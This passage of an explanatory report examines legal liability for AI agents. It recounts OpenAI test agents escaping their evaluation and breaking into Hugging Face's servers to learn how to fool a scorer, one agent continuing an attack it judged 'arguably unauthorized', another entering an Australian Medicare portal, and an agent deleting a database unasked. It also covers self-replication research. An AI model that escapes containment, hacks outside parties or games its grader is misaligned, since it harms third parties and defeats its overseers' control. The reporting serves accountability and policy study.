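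Bessent had earlier said that the US and China would use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). That aim is modest, but it could matter later, because the two countries will need tests whose results both accept if they ever want to limit what models can do.

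### Rule by two powers

Even if the talks went much better than this, and the United States and China agreed on a limit and on ways to check it, other countries might still object. The two governments that had led the race would have decided how far everyone could go. The complaint about the word "we" would apply especially strongly, because most of humanity would have had no say.

The charge is weaker if the pact restrains only its own members. An American promise not to train a certain kind of model does not restrict Brazil. But such a pact may not last, because each power would fear that someone else would build what it had given up. The serious proposals therefore also restrict states outside the agreement. Several would stop exports of AI chips to those states, and the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient would refuse such transfers by default. A country that had never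 agreed to the limit could not buy the chips it would need to exceed it, and the fewer gaps the agreement left, the more it would look like rule over everyone else.

Defenders of a pact can reply that other countries are no freer without one, because those countries have no say in what American and Chinese companies release now and would share in any catastrophe. This is a fair answer to critics who prefer the race, but not to those who would accept a limit but object to the two powers deciding where to set it, or keeping their existing models and data centres while others may never catch up. Bessent's remark that American laboratories must maintain their lead, made in the same interview as the news about human involvement, probably did not reassure these critics.

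Resentment of this kind can lead states to reject a treaty, as India did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognised the arsenals of five states, which have not disarmed, and barred all other members from having nuclear weapons. India regarded this system as discriminatory, refused to join, and built nuclear weapons of its own.

The Montreal Protocol treated outsiders better. Although it too restricted trade with non-members, it gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and paid their costs through a fund. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, and any disputed decision put to a vote needs a majority within each group. An AI agreement could copy all of this and also promise a share of the benefits from the models that remained legal. It would cost far more, though, because countries that gave up CFCs needed money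 for new refrigerators, while nobody knows what it would take to compensate a country for giving up the most capable AI.

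## How law reaches an AI agent through people and companies

States can regulate companies on their own territory without waiting for a treaty, but they cannot usefully give orders to software. A judge can order OpenAI to switch off an agent, fine the company if it refuses and seize its assets if it doesn't pay. The agent itself has no assets to seize and cannot be jailed. Law therefore reaches an agent through the people and organisations that have legal duties.

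An AI agent usually involves several people or companies. A developer trains the underlying model, a deployer builds it into a service or uses it in a business, a user gives the agent a task, and a host provides the computers it runs on. OpenAI is the developer, deployer and host of a Dot. In other cases four separate parties fill these roles, and each has a reason to blame the others.

A company may also try to blame the software. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800. The US trade regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, also refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit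 following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes a California law, signed in 2025, that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

### From a harmful act to a remedy

Suppose a chain of dental clinics pays a software company for an agent that tidies its records. The company built the agent on a model from a large AI developer. One weekend the agent mistakes the patient database for a duplicate and deletes it, along with the backup. Nobody told it to, and rebuilding the records costs $200,000. (Something similar happened in July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live business database, although the owner managed to recover the data.)

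Several things have to go right before the clinics get any money:

1. Somebody has to detect the harm. The clinics would notice a missing database on Monday morning, but they might never notice if the agent had sent a copy to a stranger.
2. Somebody has to show that the agent did it, and not an employee, a hacker or a faulty disk. The evidence is in logs, which the software company may hold or may have deleted.
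3. Somebody has to connect the agent to a person or company. This is easy if the software company sends a bill every month, and hard if the operator has hidden.
4. The clinics need a legal basis, meaning a duty that the defendant broke or a rule that makes it pay anyway.
5. A court has to be able to order a useful remedy and enforce it. A bankrupt company can't pay, and no payment brings back an X-ray that existed nowhere else.

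If each step independently had an 80% chance of success, only about a third of harmful acts would lead to a remedy. A law that only makes companies easier to sue would do little about harm that nobody notices.

### Who pays for the database

The clinics would look first at their contract with the software company, but such contracts commonly limit the company's liability to roughly what the customer has paid. The clinics have no contract with the model's developer. So their lawyers would probably turn to more general legal doctrines.

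To win a negligence claim, the clinics must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a kind of harm it should have foreseen. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent, following a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Suppose that, for $500 per customer per year, the software company could have made the agent wait for approval before deleting a backup. If each customer had a 1% chance per year of losing $200,000 from such a mistake, the expected loss was $2,000, and leaving out the approval step was careless. If the chance was 0.1%, the expected loss was only $200, and the clinics get nothing. Nobody has good figures for a new kind of agent, and the company holds most of the evidence.

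Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Courts apply it to a short list of unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under strict liability, the clinics wouldn't have to prove fault, or that anyone could have foreseen this particular accident. But courts tend to ask whether an activity carries a foreseeable and serious risk before they add it to the list, and they would probably not add tidying dental records unless a legislature required it.

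Agency law fits AI agents awkwardly. If a cleaning company sends a cleaner who carelessly throws out the clinics' records, the company has to pay, however well it chose and trained the cleaner. This liability depends on the cleaner having done something wrong. The software company seems to be in a similar position, except that software can't commit a legal wrong because it isn't a legal person. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggested in 2024 that courts judge AI programs by objective standards of behaviour, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind them responsible.

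Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. The clinics would have to show a defect, but not carelessness. For design defects, many American courts ask whether a safer design could have reduced foreseeable risks, which is close to a negligence test. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product, and whether lost data is property damage or only a financial loss, which these doctrines often don't compensate. A revised EU directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and destroyed data as damage. But the clinics couldn't claim under it, because it covers only individuals and excludes data they use professionally.

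| Doctrine | Who pays | Proof of fault? | Proof of foresight? | Main difficulty for the clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | Yes | Yes | Showing what a careful company would have done |
| Strict liability | Whoever carries on the activity | No | Not of this accident | Showing that the doctrine applies at all |
| Agency law | The business the agent works for | Not by the business, but usually by its agent | Depends on the agent's wrong | Software can't commit a legal wrong |
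| Product liability | The manufacturer | No, but of a defect | Often, if the design is at fault | Whether software is a product and data is property |

When lawyers cannot predict which doctrine a court will accept, they plead several. In June, for example, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT in a complaint whose ten counts included negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

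### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test of the whole chain. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models, running them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, when the agents escaped their test environment. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate, counted 70,000 messages on the shared board where about 700 agents coordinated the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

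The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and reached customer accounts at two other services. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer, which they thought might reject the answers they had already found a way to produce. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

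Those three accounts give the following sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents using the message board and decide not to stop the evaluation |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. It makes repairs and resumes the evaluations |
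| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it finds that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

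OpenAI received an alert two weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face's servers, and it discovered its own role nine days after the intrusion. People at the company had already seen most of the evidence. One team had seen an agent using the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not realise the board existed.

Identifying who was responsible then depended largely on OpenAI, which held the records connecting the attack to its agents. OpenAI came forward within about a day of finding the connection. Another company might have kept quiet for a long time, leaving Hugging Face to trace the attack itself.

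### Whether OpenAI broke the law

OpenAI admitted that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were its own, but the legal basis for holding the company liable was still hard to establish. Stan (2026) notes in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law would be clear if a person had carried out the attack. But the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack.

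One response is to look for the required knowledge in the agents. OpenAI published written reasoning in which an agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then carried on because of its goal. If an employee had written that at work, a court would normally treat the employee's knowledge as the employer's. With an agent, the court would have to decide whether software can know something in the legal sense, and it might well decide that it can't.

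The other response is to look at what the staff knew. On September 29 a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in California. Lotz reports that LASST argues both that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems without permission and that employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness.

Wilful blindness usually means that someone believed a fact was very likely and deliberately avoided confirming it. The June 27 alert is good evidence that staff knew agents were moving around the network in ways they shouldn't, but weaker evidence that anyone expected them to attack another company. On July 5 OpenAI investigated, made repairs and apparently thought it had solved the problem, which looks more like carelessness than avoiding the truth. Some American courts have combined what different employees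 knew, which would help LASST, but they are more reluctant to combine employees' states of mind into an intent that no single employee had.

LASST asks for an injunction, not damages. It bases its standing on the work and resources it had to divert to the incident. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios that the suit seeks "legal mechanisms that tie these harms back to a responsible human" or company.

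State governments have also acted. On August 4, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). In their letter, they said that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (quoted in City & State PA, 2026). Later that month, Alabama subpoenaed the company to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had violated state consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*).

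California sued OpenAI on November 16. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of unfair competition and of being a public nuisance, a doctrine governments have used against polluters and opioid makers. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the attack foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew was flawed. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give the state full details. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

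Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, restore money that people lost and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control, OpenAI would owe $200,000, no more than the clinics lost with their database. If it counted each Californian misled by OpenAI's safety promises, and found ten million of them, OpenAI would owe $25 billion.

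Hugging Face brought neither of these suits. A company that sells services to AI developers may have commercial reasons not to sue one of them, so it matters that a state or an advocacy group can. But such suits rely on statutes about business conduct, so even if Bonta wins, the court may never have to decide who is liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

### The Australian Medicare portal

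On June 18, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 84 days later, on September 10. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company found no evidence the agent had reached individual patient records.

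The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach two weeks after OpenAI's notice. He called its direct effects minor but said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government may also have been slow, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays in Canberra.

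The delay points to a gap in notification law. Australian privacy law requires an organisation to report serious breaches of the personal information it holds. That duty would fall on Services Australia, which owns the portal, and only if the agent saw personal information. Legislators wrote such laws assuming that the intruder would be a criminal, who wouldn't report the breach. An AI developer whose agent breaks in by accident can report it, and may be the only party that knows, so it would make sense to require the developer to report it too.

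### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks agrees that existing liability law works better than new rules. A reasonable argument for this is that developers know more about their models than regulators do, and a company that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to use that knowledge, including against dangers no legislator has thought of.

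But existing law does not match Bessent's principle. As the database example shows, a creator that took reasonable care often pays nothing. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, and that nobody might be liable for it under current law. A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan comes much closer to Bessent's principle, since it would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower rule that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

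In October the administration's Super Intelligence Force also told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing. The group said it would not tolerate late notification. But this warning is not a statute, and it is unclear which law a company would break by ignoring it.

Carolina Rossini reached a similar conclusion to Weil's in December 2026, writing that essential gaps remain in liability law for AI agents, especially for the developers of models (Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*). The database case shows why developers are hard to hold liable. The model's developer never dealt with the clinics, didn't choose the task and didn't connect the agent to the backup. It can say that the software company should have tested the agent, while the software company says that it couldn't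 see inside the model.

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Autonomy* (2020) against treating every gap as one of liability. He separates the practical problem of managing risk from the moral question of whether machines should do certain things at all, such as choosing whom to kill. He also describes a gap in legitimacy when public authorities hand their powers to an algorithm. Compensation might make up for the clinics' loss, but it would be a poor remedy for someone whom an AI agent had wrongly denied asylum, because part of the complaint is that no accountable official made the decision.

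Lawsuits also deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. A company worth $10 billion has no more to lose from causing $1 trillion of damage than from causing $10 billion, and after the worst disasters nobody would be left to sue. Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for small harms that could easily have been enormous, so that the company pays for the risk it took as well as the damage it did. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI itself calls a "warning shot", would be an obvious candidate.

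### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union has relied more on duties that apply before anyone is hurt. Its AI Act has no separate category for agents, but it defines AI systems broadly enough to include them. The Act places duties on companies according to their role. A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally, so somebody who uses a Dot to book a holiday has no deployer duties. Importers and distributors have smaller duties.

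The Act's requirements depend on the system's purpose. If an agent sorts job applications, which the Act treats as high-risk, its provider must manage risks, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer that uses it must follow the instructions, monitor it and assign someone competent to supervise it. A company that substantially modifies such a system can become its provider and take on the heavier duties. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Not all of these duties apply yet, and the agent that deleted the clinics' database would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

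The Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. This matters because OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, however, and a lawyer could argue that the agents ended up operating in such conditions. In October, Jahangir noted in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that recent incidents had intensified the debate about who should answer for harm during testing.

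Breaking the Act can lead to a fine, but the victim doesn't receive the money. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence from AI companies and to prove that the companies' fault had caused a loss. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, and some members of the European Parliament want a new one. For now, Europeans whose losses fall outside the product liability directive depend mostly on their own countries' ordinary laws.

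### The Accountability Horizon

All these laws assume that someone can fairly be held responsible for the harm. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) presents a theorem that this assumption fails once AI agents are autonomous enough.

The model consists of people and AI agents, with arrows showing whose output affects whom. The theorem is about loops that contain both. In one example, a diagnostic program informs a treatment program, a doctor reviews the recommended treatment, and the doctor's updates go back to the diagnostic program. Each AI agent in the loop has an autonomy score, which is the share of its actions that its supervisor would reject, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The treatment program's supervisor would reject 25% of its actions, and the program's beliefs are 70% independent, so it scores 0.175. The loop's autonomy,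 A, is the lowest score of any AI agent in it.

Tibebu and Shemtaga then set out four axioms for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

- Attributability: only those who causally contributed get a share.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share is more than trivial.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 100%.

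They argue that for some outcomes of a loop, nobody's foresight can exceed 1 − A, because each member has to predict an agent whose thinking is partly hidden. By the foreseeability axiom, no share can exceed 1 − A either. Attributability rules out giving a share to anyone outside the loop, because these outcomes depend only on its members. The shares of n members therefore add up to at most n(1 − A). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if A is greater than 1 − 1/n.

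That threshold is the Accountability Horizon. It is 0.5 for a loop with two members, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. In a hypothetical trading firm, a loop with three members has an autonomy of 0.62, just below the threshold. If autonomy rose to 0.70, each member could bear at most 30% of the responsibility, so 10% would belong to nobody. Audits would help only if they made the agents less autonomous. If people review what the AI agents produce but send nothing back to them, there is no loop, and the theorem doesn't apply however autonomous the agents are.

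Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the result on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which tests whether the model is consistent but not whether it describes real systems. The algebra from the axioms to the threshold is simple and correct, but the foreseeability axiom is the weak point. Suppose someone drops a brick from a motorway bridge, knowing it has a 1% chance of hitting a car, and it does. The axiom limits that person to 1% of the responsibility, so nobody is responsible for the other 99%, even though the case involves no AI and no loop. The proof that a fair division always exists below the threshold avoids such cases only by assuming that the members' foresight adds up to at least 100%.

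Courts ask whether the kind of harm that occurred was reasonably foreseeable, and a defendant who should have foreseen it may owe full damages. An AI agent's actions can have foreseeable results even when its reasoning is hidden, just as a weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves but can predict very confidently who will win. If two companies together cause a harm that can't be divided, each may be liable for all of it.

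The theorem also divides responsibility among individual people and AI agents, but an AI agent assigned 40% of the responsibility can't pay 40% of the damages. The law avoids much of this problem by treating a company as a single party. In the Hugging Face case, it matters little how blame is divided between an engineer who let the evaluation continue and an agent that ignored its own doubts, because both worked for OpenAI. The theorem is more relevant to loops that cross company boundaries, as when a developer's model, a software company's agent and a clinic's staff all react to one another.

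### Whether strict liability escapes the theorem

Strict liability drops the foreseeability axiom, which removes the contradiction. The law can then assign all the liability to one member of the loop who helped cause the harm, and the other three axioms still hold. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge something similar when they show that responsibility for very autonomous systems can be complete if a designated person accepts it regardless of causation and foresight. But strict liability doesn't have to go that far, since it can still require the defendant to have helped cause the harm.

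However, an AI model's developer is often outside the loop. Under the theorem, its causal contribution to the outcomes in question is then zero, even though it built one of the agents. This seems to be a limitation of the theorem's model and a poor reason to excuse the developer.

The drawback is that a company may have to pay for harm it could not reasonably have prevented. The usual justification is that the company profits from the activity and can insure against the losses or include them in its prices. If the agent had a 1% chance each year of destroying a customer's $200,000 database, the software company would need to charge each customer about $2,000 more a year. If spending $500 on the approval step prevented most of the losses, the company would have good reason to do so, and no judge would have to estimate the 1%. If the remaining risk still made the agent too expensive, the clinics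 might tidy their own records.

So the theorem is a reason to choose strict liability for very autonomous agents, or at least to stop making victims prove what a company foresaw. But strict liability only makes it easier to establish the legal basis for a claim. The clinics would still have to discover the loss, show that the agent caused it, and find a defendant able to pay, and some agents have no operator anyone can find.

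## AI agents whose operators cannot be found or stopped

Suppose an AI agent emails false invoices to dental clinics in the name of a real supplier and collects the money in cryptocurrency. A clinic that pays can't recover anything until it has someone to sue. The person who set the agent running may have hidden their identity, may live in a country that won't extradite them, or may have lost control of the agent. The agent may also run on thousands of computers whose owners have never heard of it. The law has different options in each case, though people tend to call all such agents uncontrollable.

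### Four cases

If an agent's operator is anonymous, investigators can start with the people and companies that rent out its server, provide its email account and change its cryptocurrency into dollars. A court can order them to hand over records. A court can also shut an operation down before anyone knows who runs it. In February 2010 Microsoft sued 27 unidentified defendants over Waledac, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. A judge in Virginia ordered the registry for .com addresses to cut off 277 domains through which the spammers controlled the network.

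Investigators may know who an operator is but be unable to arrest them because they live in a state that won't cooperate. In 2014 US prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running GameOver Zeus, a network of infected computers that criminals used to steal more than $100 million from bank accounts. Russia did not extradite him, but police from about ten countries seized servers behind the network and broke it up. Governments can also freeze such an operator's assets abroad and forbid their own companies to serve the operator. These measures cost the operator money but can't stop them from starting again at home.

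Sometimes an operator wants to stop an agent but can't. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers. He had meant it to spread quietly, but it spread so fast that thousands of computers became unusable. A friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but by then the network was too clogged for many people to receive them. A court later gave Morris probation and a fine of $10,050, but the sentence didn't fix the infected computers. An order to switch off an escaped AI agent wouldn't work either if its operator can't stop it. The law has to act earlier, by requiring operators to keep a reliable way of stopping their agents.

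Most AI agents currently have an operator who can be found. On July 28, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of hacking skills. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The agents ran on AISI's own research systems, so staff could switch them off.

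The hardest case may be an agent spread over many computers whose owners each run a small part of it. An order against one owner changes little if a thousand others keep running their parts. Authorities can still pursue the people who built the system, the people who use it, and the companies that connect the two. The US government tried most of these approaches against Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, with mixed success.

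### Models that nobody can withdraw

An operator who builds an agent on Claude or ChatGPT depends on Anthropic or OpenAI, which can monitor the agent and close the account. Open-weight models remove that dependence because their developers publish the trained parameters, which anyone with suitable hardware can run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that after release, developers permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the safeguards. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking, their built-in refusals barely hindered the work.

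The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, though the figure depends on what one measures:

| Measured by | Compared on | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |

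The most recent figure for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it will keep growing until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Epoch AI uses a different index and gets a similar average lag. The lag in hacking is longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores about as well as the best closed models from half a year earlier.

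All these comparisons use public models. A laboratory may have had a stronger model in private for some time, so open models probably lag further behind the best models that exist. But based on these figures, restricting closed models alone would probably keep a dangerous ability from anonymous operators for about three to seven months. AISI treats this as time for defenders to repair their systems.

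Governments could try to stop developers from publishing model weights. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated a ban this summer and decided against it. A ban would have hindered useful applications. Mozilla, which supports open models, describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without a signal. An American ban would also have left Chinese companies free to publish, and they make the best open-weight models. The leading American one, Amazon Ergo, is about three months behind them by Raschka's measure.

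### The dispute over distillation

American officials think that Chinese companies have kept the gap small partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Researchers at the security company Graphistry had already suggested that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, might be an illegal distillation of two American models. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked for comment.

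Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

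Both sides have an interest in their answer, and neither has published evidence that would settle it. Amazon's longer lag would make sense if distillation helped Moonshot a great deal, but Amazon may just be worse at training models. A better test would be whether the lag grows if American companies become good at spotting and blocking distillers. It should grow by months if distillation is the main reason it is short, and by much less if distillation is one of several reasons. A longer lag would give defenders more time to prepare, but it would not affect the models that people have already downloaded.

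### Copies that sustain themselves

An open-weight model still needs someone to run it. People have long worried that a model might run itself by obtaining computing power, copying itself there and keeping the copy running.

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI wrote RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test parts of an AI agent's ability to replicate itself. The five leading models they tried succeeded on many of the parts but had trouble with others, such as passing identity checks, and the researchers concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating itself. They did not test the whole process. AISI explained that a model that fails the parts probably can't do the whole, but one that passes them all might still fail to put them together.

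The latest official assessment of replication appears to be AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. AISI found that several of the necessary skills were improving, but only in controlled and simplified environments. The report is now a year old, and the models it tested are older.

In a newer study from Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether models could spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes. Small models, with up to 30 billion parameters, could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The much larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they improve at their historical rate, and that small self-replicating models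 may be possible soon afterwards.

In one test on eight simulated devices, GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four trials out of five. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that the test left out a basic protection, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound. They also write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". When they ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 real television boxes, it produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes.

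A slow replicator could still be a nuisance. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double every few days, and they stress that there would be no central place to shut them off. If the number doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month, unless the replicator ran out of vulnerable devices first. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to publicise the dangers of models that run without a provider, but its forecast is specific enough that others can soon check it.

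The law's best target here may be the device makers. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of connected products to deal with known security flaws. That won't help with a television box that is already in someone's living room and whose maker no longer exists.

### Agents with their own money

A copy of an AI agent could also pay its own running costs. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how the two technologies fit together, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn that combining AI agents with cryptocurrency and decentralised systems could create "unstoppable autonomous agents". Such an agent would hold its own funds and run where nobody, including whoever launched it, could switch it off or take its money.

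Some of the technology needed to run an AI agent whose operator cannot be found or stopped already exists. Anyone can open a cryptocurrency account without identification, and nobody can reverse a payment once the network has accepted it. Many computers keep a shared record of these payments, called a blockchain, which is designed to keep working even if some of the people who run those computers want to shut a user out. Some processors have a sealed area that can hide a program and its data from outsiders, so a host might run part of an agent without being able to read it.

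Allen and colleagues don't say that anyone has built an unstoppable agent from these. They think the meaningful integration of AI and cryptocurrency is still at a very early stage, and that researchers need to find out which of the threats are realistic. They also repeat a complaint that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". If the founders can still change a project's software, a court can order them to change it.

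### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash, a service launched in 2019, let people hide where their cryptocurrency came from. A user paid a standard amount into a common pool and later withdrew it to a new account by proving mathematically that they had made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, handled the deposits and withdrawals. In 2020 the founders deliberately gave up control of the main contracts by making them unchangeable, so that nobody could remove them or refuse a customer.

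Tornado Cash was as useful to thieves as it was to its other users. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, although that was close to the total amount that had ever passed through it. The figure included $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking team.

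Six users sued, with money from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They lost in the district court but won on appeal. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, decided in November 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit started from the wording of the sanctions law, which lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The court reasoned roughly as follows:

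1. Something is property only if a person can own it.
2. Owning a thing involves being able to keep other people from using it.
3. Nobody, including the developers, can keep anyone from using the unchangeable contracts.
4. So the contracts are not property, and the Treasury had no power to block them.

The results of the sanctions supported the third step, because the contracts kept working for anyone willing to break the law, including the North Koreans. The Treasury also argued that the programs counted as contracts or services, which its regulations treat as kinds of property. The court replied that a contract needs at least two parties, and that the software was a tool people might use to provide a service. It accepted that criminals' use of such software was a real problem but said Congress would have to fix the law. The ruling did not cover smart contracts that somebody can still change.

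The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. A month later the district court held that they had been unlawful and barred the government from enforcing them.

The authorities had more success against the developers of Tornado Cash than against the software. Dutch police arrested one of them, Alexey Pertsev, two days after the Treasury announced the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed, and in February 2025 the court released him under electronic monitoring to prepare his case. He had argued that nobody could control what users did with Tornado Cash. The judges answered that he and his colleagues had designed it that way and could have built in measures to deal with abuse.

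American prosecutors charged the other two founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in 2023. Semenov was still at large when Storm went on trial in New York in July 2025. The jury found Storm guilty of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. About two weeks later, on August 21, a senior Justice Department official said the department would not bring new charges of this kind against developers of truly decentralised software who had no control over users' money. At the end of September Storm asked the judge to overturn the verdict. The government had been able to prosecute people behind a program it could not stop, but was reluctant to take such prosecutions too far.

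### What carries over to AI agents

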